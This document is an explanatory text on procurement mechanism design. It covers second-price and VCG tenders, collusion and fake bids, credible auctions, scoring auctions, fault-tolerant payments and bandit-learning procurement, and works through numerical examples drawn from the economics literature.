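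Myerson's rule requires the buyer to know *F*, but the buyer may not know it if the product is new. In *Procurement without Priors*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) ask what a buyer can guarantee itself when it knows only how much it values the goods. They study a single supplier that can deliver any quantity, and they measure the buyer's gain as a fraction of the largest surplus possible at the supplier's true cost. A guarantee in money would be useless, since costs might be so high that there is almost no surplus to share.

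One mechanism pays the supplier a fixed share of the buyer's value for whatever quantity it delivers. Suppose a town values *q* kilometers of resurfaced road at 20√*q* and offers half of that, 10√*q*. If each kilometer costs 1, the supplier maximizes its profit by resurfacing 25 kilometers. The town gets road worth 100 and pays 50, which leaves it 50. The efficient quantity is 100 kilometers, which would produce a surplus of 100, so the town keeps half of the possible surplus. If each kilometer costs 2, the supplier resurfaces 6.25 kilometers and the town keeps 25 out of a possible 50, which is again half.

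More generally, let the buyer's value be proportional to *q* raised to a power σ between 0 and 1. If every unit costs the supplier the same, the best share to offer is σ, which guarantees the buyer a fraction σ^(σ/(1−σ)) of the possible surplus. This fraction is close to 1 when σ is near 0 and falls toward 1/*e*, about 37%, as σ approaches 1. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no other mechanism guarantees more. For example, if the supplier's share fell as the quantity grew, then for some unit cost the supplier would produce too little.

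The guarantee is weaker if later units may cost more than earlier ones. The town should then offer about 41% of its value, which guarantees it about 41% of the possible surplus. For other values of σ the guarantee is roughly 1 − σ, so it is close to zero when the buyer values each extra unit nearly as much as the one before.

A buyer with a single indivisible job has no such guarantee. If it values the job at 100 and offers its only possible supplier 90, the supplier's cost may be 91, and if it offers 100, it keeps nothing. Results that Bergemann and colleagues cite for sellers imply that some knowledge of the range of the surplus would help. A buyer who knew that the surplus was between 1 and 100 could randomize its offer to guarantee itself 1/(1 + ln 100), or about 18%, of the surplus on average. A second supplier could help much more. With A and B competing, VCG leaves the buyer 25 of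 the possible 40.

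## Why do few buyers use second-price tenders?

Vickrey expected the second-price rule to benefit both sides in most cases, but few buyers have adopted it. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) lists procurement among the uses of pay-as-bid auctions, and government bonds, collectible stamps and internet advertising among the uses of second-price auctions. In *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, Rothkopf (2007) knew of no business that had used VCG in its general form, for several different items at once.

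Stamp dealers discovered the second-price rule long before Vickrey. The earliest case that Lucking-Reiley found (*Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, 2000) was a sale by mail in Northampton, Massachusetts, in 1893. The dealers promised to sell each lot for 1 to 10 cents more than the second-highest bid. In 1897 a New York dealer, William P. Brown, explained to customers that if the bids were $1.60, $2 and $10, for example, the highest bidder would pay $2.10. Several hundred firms had run such sales by the time Vickrey's paper appeared.

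*The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) reports that exchanges for display advertising generally used second-price auctions at the time and that Facebook used VCG. Google considered VCG for search advertising in 2002 but shelved it because its engineers were busy with its fast-growing existing auction, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their usual bids. In late 2012, Google introduced a rule close to VCG for ads that match the text of a web page.

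Open auctions lead to the same result as second-price tenders and are common, which makes the rarity of second-price tenders more puzzling. Rothkopf mentions the use of open auctions in industrial procurement. A good explanation must apply more strongly to the sealed version than to the open one. The high price that the buyer pays A under VCG is not a good explanation, because the buyer pays about 75 either way.

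### Collusion

Suppose A, B and C agree that A will win and that B and C will bid 100. A bids its true cost of 60 and receives 100 instead of 75, so it has an extra 25 to share with B and C.

B cannot gain by breaking the agreement. If it bids between 60 and 100, it still loses, and A will see from the lower price that someone has cheated. If it bids below 60, it wins but receives only 60 for work that costs it 75. C is in the same position.

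In a pay-as-bid tender, A has to submit the high bid itself. If it bids 90, B can cheat by bidding just under 90 and earn almost 15. A must therefore pay B about 15 not to cheat. That leaves A with 15 of its profit of 30, which it could have earned without any agreement by bidding just under 75. Firms that meet repeatedly may still be able to collude, because they can punish cheating in later tenders.

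Rothkopf lists collusion as a weakness of VCG but notes that open auctions are also vulnerable to it. In an open auction, B and C can drop out early, and if B stays in, A can respond at once. Collusion may explain why buyers prefer pay-as-bid tenders to both formats, but not why they choose open auctions over sealed second-price tenders. A price ceiling also limits the gains from collusion. With a ceiling of 80, the three firms could extract only 5 more than the competitive price.

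### Fake bids

A dishonest buyer is a problem more specific to the sealed format. After opening the bids, the buyer can claim that it received another bid of 61, and pay A 61 instead of 75. A cannot detect the lie if it sees only the price. This trick is useless in a pay-as-bid tender, because A knows what it bid.

Jeff Purser, who ran stamp auctions in the 1980s, told Lucking-Reiley that he once charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower, because a bank loan was due. Purser's wife, who helped run the business, said she would accept this only if the next catalog promised the second-price rule "unless we need the money". Purser recalculated the invoices and gave up running auctions. A veteran stamp collector told Lucking-Reiley that he bid conservatively in such sales and sent no bids to firms he did not trust.

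Vickrey foresaw the problem and proposed that bidders deliver their bids to a trustworthy holder, who would certify them and pass them on together. The buyer would then show the winner the bid that set the price. He saw that this might not stop a corrupt official. For example, the official and A could bribe B to keep quiet while the official ignored B's bid, so that A received 90. Rothkopf adds that a buyer who can roughly guess the bids can ask an ally to submit a bid of 65 before the deadline. If the ally wins by mistake, the buyer may be able to find a reason to disqualify the ally.

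Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested what people do when the seller can cheat. In each round, two bidders with values between 0 and 100 competed to buy an item from a third participant, who kept the revenue. In one version, the rules called for the second price, but the seller could charge anything up to the winner's bid. Participants changed partners every round, so sellers had no reputation to protect.

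| Format | Predicted bid, as a share of value | Average observed bid, as a share of value | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays own bid | 0.50 | 0.74 | 50 |
| Second price, seller can cheat | 0.50 | 0.83 | 53 |
| Second price, seller cannot cheat | 1.00 | 1.01 | 36 |

Of the 48 sellers who could cheat, 45 did so at least once. On average, sellers took 60% of the gap between the two bids. Bidders responded by bidding less than they did when sellers could not break the price rule, although not as little as theory predicted. In another version, the instructions said only that the seller could choose the price, without mentioning a second-price rule. Sellers then took 27 percentage points more of the gap, so some of their earlier restraint was probably reluctance to break a stated rule.

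The prices suggest another reason to avoid honest second-price auctions. Theory predicted an average price of 33 in every version, but sellers earned 50 when winners paid their own bids and only 36 under the honest second-price rule. If suppliers compete as fiercely in pay-as-bid tenders, buyers will pay less than in second-price ones. However, the participants were laboratory volunteers who earned about £19 each, and experienced contractors may hold out for higher margins.

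### Which rules will a self-interested buyer follow?

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) imagine an organizer who telephones the bidders one at a time. The organizer can break the rules only in ways that no single bidder could detect, so what each bidder sees must be consistent with an honest auction in which the others had different information. A fake bid of 61 meets this condition. An auction is credible if the organizer still prefers to follow the rules.

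Akbarpour and Li study auctions that are as profitable as possible for the organizer. They assume that bidders look alike beforehand and that only the winner makes a payment. In the equivalent tender, only the winner receives one. Such an auction can have any two of the following properties, but not all three:

- Each bidder sends a single sealed message.
- Each bidder has a dominant strategy.
- The organizer has no reason to cheat.

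A second-price tender gives the buyer a reason to cheat, but the alternatives also have drawbacks. Bidders have no dominant strategy in a pay-as-bid tender, and they may have to send more than one message in an open auction.

An open auction discourages cheating by making it risky. Suppose that the buyer values the job at 100 and that each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the best price ceiling is 50. The price has fallen to 40, and only one supplier is left. If the buyer stops there, it gains 60. If it pretends that a rival is still bidding and tries 39, it could gain 61. But there is a 1 in 40 chance that the last supplier would drop out and leave the buyer with nothing, so its average gain would be 61 × 39/40, or about 59.5. In a second-price tender, the buyer sees the winner's cost before it cheats, so it takes no such risk.

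This result depends on the ceiling. Without it, the last rival might drop out at 75. The buyer would then get 25 by stopping, but an average of 26 × 74/75, or about 25.7, by trying 74. An open auction that always hires the cheapest supplier is therefore not credible if the buyer can talk to each supplier privately. If all suppliers announce their bids publicly and at the same time, even a second-price auction becomes credible.

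Pay-as-bid auctions may be less trustworthy than Akbarpour and Li's result suggests. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) studies a seller whose own cost is private. The best minimum price usually depends on that cost, so bidders cannot tell whether the seller has set the price honestly. The paper shows that in this case no sealed-bid auction can be both credible and as profitable as possible, but an open ascending auction can.

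Technology offers another way to stop fake bids. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes Ferreira and Weinberg's "deferred-revelation auction", in which bidders commit to hidden bids on a blockchain and reveal them later. The organizer must therefore commit to any fake bids before seeing the real ones. For a standard class of probability distributions, this auction is credible, gives bidders a dominant strategy and earns as much as any other auction. Chitra and colleagues later showed that any public broadcast channel can replace the blockchain.

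### Revealing the winner's cost

A second-price tender can also weaken A's bargaining position after it wins. If the bids become public, A's subcontractors and workers learn that it will receive 75 for a job it would have done for 60. Suppose they can bargain for a third of that gap. A then keeps 10 of its 15 profit. If it had bid 72, the visible gap would have been 3, and A would have kept 14.

Bidding honestly is then no longer a dominant strategy, because how far A should raise its bid depends on what its rivals will bid. Rothkopf and two coauthors showed in 1990 that suppliers in this position raise their bids enough to recover, on average, everything that outsiders take from them, so the buyer bears the cost. An open auction avoids this because A can win at 75 without revealing that it would have gone down to 60.

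The gap between the winner's bid and the price can also embarrass a government. When New Zealand sold radio spectrum in second-price auctions, one firm that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6, and another that bid NZ$7 million paid NZ$5,000. In a tender, voters might ask why an agency is paying 75 when A offered to do the work for 60. The agency could answer that A would not have bid 60 under a pay-as-bid rule, but this is hard to explain to someone who has just seen the bids.

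Keeping the winner's bid secret helps only partly. Vickrey's check on the price requires the buyer to show the winner the second-lowest bid, but nobody has to publish the winner's own bid. But the buyer still learns the winner's cost and may try to renegotiate. Cryptographers have designed auctions that conceal more, though Rothkopf knew of none in use in 2007.

### Honesty that bidders do not recognize

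In Dianat and Freer's honest second-price auctions, only 18% of bids matched the bidder's value, and 39% were above it. Bidding above value in an auction is the same mistake as bidding below cost in a tender. In 1987, Kagel, Harstad and Levin found that people were much more likely to play the dominant strategy in an open auction with a moving price than in a sealed second-price auction.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, offers the explanation that honest bidding in a second-price tender is dominant but not obviously dominant. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any other strategy, judged from the point where the two first diverge. Suppose A's cost is 60 and it is choosing between sealed bids of 60 and 59. A bid of 59 might win at a price of 90 and earn 30, while a bid of 60 might lose and earn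 nothing, so honesty does not look safer at first sight. To see that it is dominant, A must compare the two bids separately for each bid its rivals might make.

In an open auction, A needs no such reasoning. When the price is 70, A earns zero if it drops out and at least zero if it stays in until 60. Once the price reaches 60, A cannot earn anything by staying in longer. Li proved that, when each supplier either gets the job or does not, all mechanisms with obviously dominant strategies are essentially open auctions of this kind, although the price may move differently for each supplier.

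Li tested the theory on three pairs of mechanisms. Both mechanisms in a pair should have produced the same results, but only one had obviously dominant strategies. In all three pairs, participants played the dominant strategy significantly more often in the obvious version, even after five rounds with feedback. The experiments support the use of open auctions, but obviousness may not be the only cause of the difference. Bidders in an open auction can also watch the price move and see their rivals leave, which may help them learn.

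Li also found that rules give participants obviously dominant strategies exactly when an organizer can carry them out using only promises that each participant can check individually. An open auction is therefore both simpler for bidders and easier for them to trust than a second-price tender.

### Absent bidders and later jobs

Two of Rothkopf's other objections also apply to a single contract, but they don't explain why buyers prefer open auctions. The first is that a supplier with no chance of winning has no reason to bid, even though its bid may set the price. If bidding costs B anything and B is sure that A is cheaper, B won't bid, and A will receive 90 instead of 75.

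One of Rothkopf's examples can be restated as a tender with two firms and a ceiling of 100. The first firm's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, and the second firm's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the second firm stays away whenever its cost is above 50, the buyer's average payment rises from 54.2 to 66.7. A ceiling of 50 would prevent this increase, but the buyer would have to know the range of the first firm's costs to set it correctly. An open auction without such a ceiling has the same weakness.

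The second objection is that the next tender may affect how suppliers bid in this one. Suppose a buyer awards two identical jobs one after the other. There are three suppliers, each able to do only one job, with costs equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Vickrey's analysis of successive sales implies that a supplier with a cost of 60 should bid 80 in the first tender. If it narrowly loses that tender, its only remaining rival has a cost between 60 and 100, so it can expect an average price of 80 in the second. The supplier therefore has to consider its rivals' costs, which it could ignore if there were only one tender.

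### Problems that require several jobs

About half of Rothkopf's thirteen reasons concern auctions with many items. For example, a bidder may have to price every possible combination, and finding the best set of bids can take too much computing time. Ausubel and Milgrom focus on four other weaknesses: very low revenue for a seller, revenue that can fall when bidders join or bid more, collusion among losing bidders, and bidders who use several names. None of the four can occur if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, which is always the case when there is only one item.

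Narahari's supply-chain example shows how the last two arise. A pair of firms with costs of 10 each beat a pair with costs of 5 and 20, and each winner received 15.

Suppose one company owns both firms in the first pair. Bidding under its own name, it would receive 25, the cost of the alternative. If it entered its two plants as separate firms, it would receive 15 for each, or 30 in total. If both plants also claimed a cost of zero, it would receive 25 for each, or 50 in total.

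The losing pair can also profit by colluding. If both members report zero, they win and receive 20 each. Their total payment of 40 exceeds their combined cost of 25, although the first pair could have done the work for 20.

Neither trick works with a single job. B or C can win only by bidding below 60, and the winner would then receive at most 60, which is less than either firm's cost. If A enters a second bid of 70 under another name, it reduces its own payment from 75 to 70.

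### Dividing the work among suppliers

A buyer may have good reason not to give the whole job to one firm, since a single supplier may fail, raise its prices once its rivals have gone, or stop trying to cut costs (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026, *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*). These concerns also apply to pay-as-bid tenders, so they are objections to having a single winner, not to the second-price rule in particular. The paper studies networks that buy computing work from anyone who offers it, but its method applies to any job that the buyer can divide.

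They give each supplier a share of the work proportional to 1/*b*^α, where *b* is its bid and α is a number the buyer chooses. A high α gives nearly all the work to the lowest bidder, while an α close to zero divides it almost equally. If α is 2 and A, B and C bid their true costs, their shares are 48%, 31% and 21%. The work then costs 71 instead of 60.

Honest bidding can still be a dominant strategy, but the buyer pays more. Each supplier must receive the cost of its share plus a profit equal to the sum of the shares it would have received at every higher cost. Without a ceiling on bids, the payments would total about 167 for a job worth 100 to the buyer. A ceiling of 100 reduces them to about 93, compared with 75 when A does the whole job.

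Bidding under false names now becomes profitable. With the ceiling of 100, A could enter twice at 60 and raise its share from 48% to 65% and its profit from about 14 to 18. More names would bring it still more work. This may not matter to a town that knows its local builders, but it is a serious problem for a network that cannot verify who its suppliers are.

Garimidi and colleagues suggest two alternatives, neither of which makes honesty a dominant strategy. In the first, the buyer sets a fixed budget and suppliers pay to compete for it. Each supplier receives a share of the work and the budget in proportion to its payment. A supplier gains nothing by using several names, because two payments of 5 earn the same share as one payment of 10. If the budget is 100 and everyone knows the costs, A does 62% of the work, B does 38% and C stays out. The suppliers' payments reduce the buyer's net spending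 to about 85. But a supplier that misjudges its rivals can lose money.

The second alternative keeps the original formula for dividing the work but pays each supplier its own bid for its share. A supplier that bids at least its cost cannot lose money, and the payments are easy to understand. However, the scheme is again vulnerable to suppliers bidding under false names. In calculations with α equal to 4 and 16 suppliers, none more than twice as expensive as the cheapest, the work cost at most 40% more than if the cheapest supplier had done it all.

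## What changes when suppliers differ in quality as well as cost?

So far, we have assumed that all suppliers would do the job equally well and that each supplier's type is a single number, but VCG requires neither assumption. If each supplier's private information affects only its own costs, VCG is truthful and efficient however many numbers that information contains. The usual proof for a second-price tender compares one cost with one price. The Groves proof doesn't, so it shows that a firm with 50 private cost figures has the same reason to report them all honestly as a firm with one.

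Quality causes difficulties when the buyer cannot specify it in the contract. A supplier may know something about its own reliability that affects the buyer's payoff directly, or nobody may know how good a supplier is until it has done some work.

### Quality written into the contract

Suppose the job comes in two versions, and the buyer can check which one it has received. The buyer values standard work at 100 and premium work at 140. Supplier A's costs are 60 for standard and 120 for premium, and Supplier B's are 75 and 85. The surplus from each possible contract is as follows.

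| Supplier | Standard work | Premium work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 |
| B | 25 | 55 |

Under VCG, the buyer hires B to do premium work. Without B, the buyer would hire A to do standard work, and the surplus would be 40. B therefore receives 140 − 40 = 100 and makes a profit of 15, while the buyer gains 40.

With two versions of the job, B faces two critical payments. Each equals the buyer's value for that version minus the surplus of 40 the buyer could get without B, so B would be paid 60 for standard work or 100 for premium. B would lose 15 on standard work and earn 15 on premium, and VCG assigns it the premium work. Misreporting its costs cannot change these prices and can only make the buyer choose the wrong version or supplier. For example, if B claimed that standard work would cost it 35, the buyer would order standard work for 60 and B would lose 15. A's two prices are 45 and 85,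 both below its costs, so A prefers not to win.

The buyer could instead fix the version in advance and run an ordinary second-price tender. If it asked for standard work, A would win at 75 and the buyer would gain 25. If it asked for premium work, B would win at 120 and the buyer would gain 20. VCG gives the buyer 40 because it lets A's cheap standard offer compete with B's premium one.

### Scoring auctions

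Many buyers compare offers that differ in quality by using a scoring auction. The buyer publishes a formula that combines price and quality into a score, and the offer with the highest score wins. American highway agencies use a simple version called "A+B bidding", which multiplies the number of days the work will take by the daily cost of delay to road users and adds the result to the price. If a day costs $10,000, a bid of $10 million and 200 days counts as $12 million. Asker and Cantillon (2008) report in *Properties of scoring auctions* that 38 states used this method for large, urgent projects by 2003. European Union rules have also required public buyers that judge bids on more than price to publish the weight of each criterion.

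Suppose the score is the buyer's value minus the price. If each supplier offered its best version at cost, A would score 40 and B 55. In a second-score auction, the winner can deliver any combination of price and quality that matches the runner-up's score. B wins and must deliver a score of 40, either by doing standard work at 60 or premium work at 100. These are its two prices under VCG, and it again chooses premium.

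To see why one number is enough to describe each supplier here, write *v*(*Q*) for the value that the formula gives to quality *Q*, and *c*(*Q*) for the supplier's cost. A supplier that must deliver a score of *s* can charge *v*(*Q*) − *s*, so its profit is

*v*(*Q*) − *c*(*Q*) − *s*

The required score *s* does not affect which quality is most profitable. Only the largest value of *v*(*Q*) − *c*(*Q*), which Asker and Cantillon call the supplier's pseudotype, matters for competition. A's pseudotype is 40. A firm with costs of 70 and 100 would also have a pseudotype of 40 and would compete in the same way as A, although its best version would be premium instead of standard.

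Asker and Cantillon proved that reducing each supplier to its pseudotype loses no equilibrium that matters, even in a first-score auction, where the winner must deliver the score it offered. Known results about single-cost tenders therefore carry over. For example, the buyer does equally well on average under first-score and second-score rules if all the pseudotypes come from the same distribution, even if one firm is good at working fast and another at using better materials. Asker and Cantillon's result requires a score that falls one for one with the price. It also requires suppliers' information to be independent, unless the auction gives them a dominant strategy.

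A formula that reflects the buyer's true values leads to an efficient choice, but the buyer may gain more by understating the value of quality. Asker and Cantillon credit Che with showing in 1993 that a scoring auction can give the buyer the best possible result when each supplier's private information is one number, and that the best formula then often gives quality less weight than the buyer's true values would. Suppose the published formula in the example values premium work at only 130. B's best score falls to 45, which still beats A's 40, and B must now supply premium work for 90 instead of 100.

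The risk is similar to that of a low price ceiling. If premium work had cost B 95, B would have scored 35. A would then have won with standard work at 65, leaving the buyer 35 instead of the 40 it would have had under honest scoring. The buyer must also keep to its formula even when it no longer likes it after seeing the bids. This is easier for public agencies, whose calls for tender are usually legally binding.

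When each supplier has several private cost figures, the buyer still gains by distorting quality, but no scoring auction whose score is linear in price can achieve the best possible result. Asker and Cantillon (2010) extended the theory of the best mechanism to this case and compared that mechanism with simpler procedures. In their numerical examples, scoring auctions did almost as well.

### The work of reporting every cost

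Under VCG, each supplier must report its cost for every version of the job. This is easy with two versions, but a job with ten optional features has 1,024. In a scoring auction, a supplier can use the published formula to find its best version and submit only that offer.

The alternative is a menu auction, in which suppliers submit prices for many versions and the buyer chooses one without announcing its preferences beforehand. Asker and Cantillon show that in the second-price form, the only dominant strategy is to submit the true cost of every version, and the buyer does exactly as well as with honest scoring. Preparing so many prices takes effort, so real suppliers may leave some versions out.

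Keeping the formula secret also makes it easier for the buyer to cheat. After opening the menus, the buyer could claim that it values standard work at 110. A's offer would then seem to create a surplus of 50, and the buyer could pay B 90 instead of 100. This works like a fake bid, but the buyer only has to lie about how much it values the work.

Suppliers lose nothing under the second-price rule when the buyer hides how much it values quality, but under a pay-as-bid rule the secrecy changes how they bid. Asker and Cantillon proved that pay-as-bid menu auctions are always inefficient. Suppliers want a larger margin from a buyer who cares a lot about quality, and they distort the versions they offer to stop such a buyer from choosing a cheaper one. If the buyer asks for a single offer without publishing a scoring formula, suppliers have to guess which version it wants. If B guessed that the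 buyer wouldn't pay for premium work and offered only standard, A would win and the surplus would fall from 55 to 40.

### A chance of success that only the supplier knows

Now suppose there is only one version of the job, but the work may fail. Success is worth 100 to the buyer and failure is worth nothing. Firm A would spend 30 and succeed with probability 0.5. Firm B would spend 40 and succeed with probability 0.9. Each firm privately knows its own cost and probability of success. Hiring A would create an expected surplus of 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20, and hiring B would create 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50, so the buyer should hire B.

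Porter, Ronen and colleagues showed in *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (2008) that the ordinary VCG formula does not work here. It would pay the winner the buyer's expected value, based on the winner's own report, minus the best surplus available without the winner. If both firms were honest, B would win and receive 90 − 20 = 70. But if A claimed to be certain of success, its reported surplus would be 70 and it would win. It would receive 100 − 50 = 50 whether or not the work succeeded, and make a profit of 20. The buyer would pay 50 for an attempt worth 50 on average, so its expected gain would be zero.

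The Groves proof fails because the welfare of everyone except A now depends on A's type. The buyer's payoff from hiring A has to be estimated from A's report, so A can raise its payment by exaggerating. B could likewise raise its payment from 70 to 80 by claiming certainty.

Paying only for success does not by itself stop a supplier from overstating its chance of success. If the buyer offered a fixed 80 for success and nothing for failure, A would expect to receive 40 for an attempt that costs 30, so it would still claim to be certain of succeeding in order to get the job.

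Porter and colleagues solve this by replacing the reported chance of success with the actual result. The winner receives 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and in both cases the buyer deducts the best surplus it could have had without the winner. The table compares B's outcome if both firms are honest with A's outcome if it wins by claiming certainty.

| | B wins honestly | A wins by claiming certainty |
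|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 20 | 50 |
| Payment after success | 80 | 50 |
| Payment after failure | −20 | −50 |
| Average payment | 70 | 0 |
| Cost of the attempt | 40 | 30 |
| Average profit | 30 | −30 |

The winner's average profit is its true chance of success times 100, minus its true cost and the deduction. This equals the true average surplus minus an amount the winner cannot influence, so the Groves proof applies again. Honesty is a dominant strategy because B's payment depends on A's report but not on A's actual reliability.

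The buyer gains 20 whether the project succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the buyer gets work worth 100 and pays B 80, and if it fails, B pays the buyer 20. In effect, the buyer sells the project to B for 20, and B takes all the risk.

This rule also gives B a reason to do the work. Under the ordinary formula, B could have taken its 70 and made no attempt. In *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*, Zhang and de Weerdt give a similar example of a firm that doubles its profit by not carrying out its part of a plan. Under the new rule, B would lose 20 by doing nothing and earn 30 on average by trying. The protection is weaker when one supplier's task cannot start until another supplier has succeeded, because each supplier's payoff then depends on the other's true reliability.

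### Fines, poor suppliers and disputed results

An honest supplier does not lose on average, but it can lose heavily in a single tender. One time in ten, B fails, losing the 40 it spent on the attempt and paying the buyer another 20. The possible loss is larger in an example from Porter and colleagues. The winner spends 60 on an attempt with a 0.9 chance of success, receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. Its average profit is 19, but it loses 170 if it fails.

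Some firms could not pay such a fine, so they would again have a reason to lie. Suppose A's cost were 20 instead of 30. If A won by claiming it was certain to succeed and could pay the fine of 50, its average payment would be zero and it would lose 20. If it could not pay any of the fine, its average payment would be 25 and it would gain 5. The buyer could demand the 50 as a deposit before work begins, but this would exclude good suppliers that are short of cash.

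The buyer could instead raise the payments until no supplier ever owes money. To keep suppliers honest, it must then pay each one a fixed extra amount, whether that supplier wins or loses. With the original costs, this amount is 50 for A and 20 for B. A would lose and still receive 50, while B would receive 100 for success, or 90 on average. The buyer would spend an average of 140 on an attempt worth 90. Porter and colleagues considered paying suppliers enough to protect them from any loss, but rejected the idea for a similar reason.

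Suppliers must also be willing to judge the contract by its average profit. B earns 40 if it succeeds and loses 60 if it fails. Its average profit is 30, but a cautious firm might still turn down the gamble. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings showed in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* that the method of Porter and colleagues works if and only if the participants are risk-neutral.

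If the buyer can check costs after the work, it can greatly reduce the winner's risk. Porter and colleagues propose repaying the winner's actual cost and giving every supplier a small share of the surplus. Suppose the share is 10%. If B succeeds, the surplus is 60, so B receives 46 for work that cost it 40. If B fails, the surplus is −40 and B receives 36, so its worst loss is 4 instead of 60. A receives the same bonus or penalty without doing any work, and the buyer keeps 40 of the average surplus of 50. Since each supplier's bonus depends on whether the chosen firm is as good as it claimed, honesty is best only if the others are honest too.

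All these payments require a reliable way to tell success from failure. The buyer cannot be the judge, because after a successful job it would gain 20 by admitting the success but 120 by denying it and collecting the fine. Even honest parties may disagree about whether a job succeeded. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* points out that the method of Porter and colleagues relies entirely on the supplier's own view of its chances, although a buyer may sometimes think a job has failed when the supplier thinks it has succeeded.

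### Quality that nobody knows at first

A supplier may not know how well its work will suit a particular buyer. A buyer that needs similar jobs done many times can learn this by hiring different suppliers and comparing their results. It learns only about the supplier it hires, so it must sometimes give work to a firm that does not look best. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who can find out which of several slot machines pays best only by playing them.

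Private costs make this harder because a supplier can use its report to influence what the buyer learns. Suppose a buyer has two identical jobs and always hires whichever supplier looks best at the time. Supplier A's work is worth 100 to the buyer and costs A 60. Supplier B's work costs B 65 and is equally likely to be worth 130 or 70, but nobody will know which until B has done a job. Each supplier reports its cost once, before the first job, and B reports truthfully.

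If A is also honest, its surplus of 40 beats B's expected surplus of 35. The buyer hires A for both jobs and pays it 65 each time, so A earns 10 in total. If A instead reports a cost of 70, the buyer gives B the first job and learns what B's work is worth. Half the time it is worth 130, and A gets nothing. The other half, it is worth 70, so B's surplus is only 5. The buyer then hires A for the second job and pays it 95, which gives A a profit of 35. Lying therefore earns A 17.5 on average.

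Each payment in this example is the correct VCG payment for that job, given what the buyer believes at the time. With only one job, A could not have gained by lying. It gains here because its report for the first job changes the evidence the buyer uses to set the price of the second.

*Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies this problem for a buyer with a long series of jobs. Its main application is the electricity market, where an operator might pay firms to provide backup power or use less electricity. The value of each firm's help may depend on circumstances such as the weather, which the operator can see before it chooses a firm. Each firm reports its cost once, at the start.

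They measure a method by its regret, the total surplus it loses over *T* jobs compared with a buyer that knew every supplier's quality from the beginning. If suppliers were sure to be honest, the buyer could use the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) method. It adds a bonus to each supplier's estimated quality, subtracts the reported cost, and hires the supplier with the highest total. The bonus is larger for suppliers that have done less work, so the buyer keeps testing them until it has enough evidence. UCB's regret is of order √*T*, ignoring slowly growing factors. However, its awards depend on reported costs from the first job onward, so suppliers may gain by lying as A did.

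### Testing suppliers without looking at their reports

Chen and colleagues restore exact honesty with a method called explore-then-commit:

1. For the first *M* jobs, the buyer shares out the work without looking at the reports, and pays each supplier it hires the highest possible cost.
2. It uses the results to estimate each supplier's quality, and then fixes these estimates permanently.
3. For the remaining jobs, it runs VCG with the fixed estimates.

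A supplier cannot influence the testing or the estimates. Once they are fixed, the remaining jobs are ordinary VCG tenders, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Bad estimates can lead the buyer to choose the wrong supplier, but they do not make lying profitable. In the two-firm example, the buyer would test B whatever A reported, so A would gain nothing by reporting 70.

The buyer pays for this by learning slowly. Each test can lose some surplus, so the tests cost an amount of order *M*. With *M* tests, the errors in the estimates are of order 1/√*M*, and the buyer suffers from them on almost all of the *T* jobs. The total loss is therefore of order

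*M* + *T*/√*M*

More testing raises the first term and lowers the second. The best balance sets *M* at order *T*^(2/3), which makes the regret of order *T*^(2/3) too. For a million jobs, *T*^(2/3) is 10,000 and √*T* is 1,000. These figures omit constants, so they show how the methods compare as the number of jobs grows but do not predict actual losses. The calculation assumes that the buyer tests every supplier often enough in every kind of circumstance.

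An earlier result suggests that a loss of this size is hard to avoid. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (2008) proved that, under certain conditions, every truthful mechanism that makes no random choices has regret of at least order *T*^(2/3). In such mechanisms, bids cannot affect which supplier gets a job whose result will influence later awards. The limit depends on the conditions. *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) describes a truthful mechanism without random choices whose regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*, which is about 14 for a million jobs.

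### Freezing the prices but not the learning

Chen and colleagues also propose a faster method that is only approximately truthful. The buyer again begins by running tests without using the reports, but needs only about √*T* of them. It uses the results to fix the estimates it uses to calculate payments. It then chooses suppliers by UCB and keeps improving its quality estimates, but never uses the new evidence to change a price. If suppliers are honest, the regret is of order √*T*, the same as for UCB alone.

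A supplier's report cannot change its own price, but it can affect how often the supplier gets work. This matters because the frozen prices come from a short test and will be slightly wrong. Suppose A's correct price is 75 but its frozen price is 78. If A's cost is 76, the buyer will gradually learn not to hire A. But A would earn 2 on every job, so it gains by understating its cost to keep the work. If the frozen price is instead 72 and A's cost is 74, A will win jobs on which it loses 2. It would do better to overstate its cost or withdraw, so the participation constraint also holds only approximately.

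Chen and colleagues show that a supplier's total gain from lying over *T* jobs is at most of order *T*^(3/4), so the average gain per job is at most of order *T*^(−1/4). This bound shrinks slowly as *T* grows. If costs lie between 0 and 1, *T*^(−1/4) is about 0.03 for a million jobs. The result also requires that, in every kind of circumstance, the best choice beats the next best by a margin that can shrink only slowly as *T* grows.

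A longer test would make the frozen prices more accurate but would waste more surplus. No choice of frozen prices avoids this compromise. Chen and colleagues proved that any method of this type with regret of order √*T* must, in the worst case, leave a possible gain from lying of about order *T*^(3/4).

They also simulated both methods with three suppliers and three kinds of circumstance. In one version, a computer searched for profitable false reports, using more information than real suppliers would have. The table gives the total surplus lost, scaled so that a single job is worth at most 1.

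| Number of jobs | Frozen prices, honest reports | Frozen prices, strategic reports | Explore-then-commit, honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 712 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 1,786 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 5,235 |

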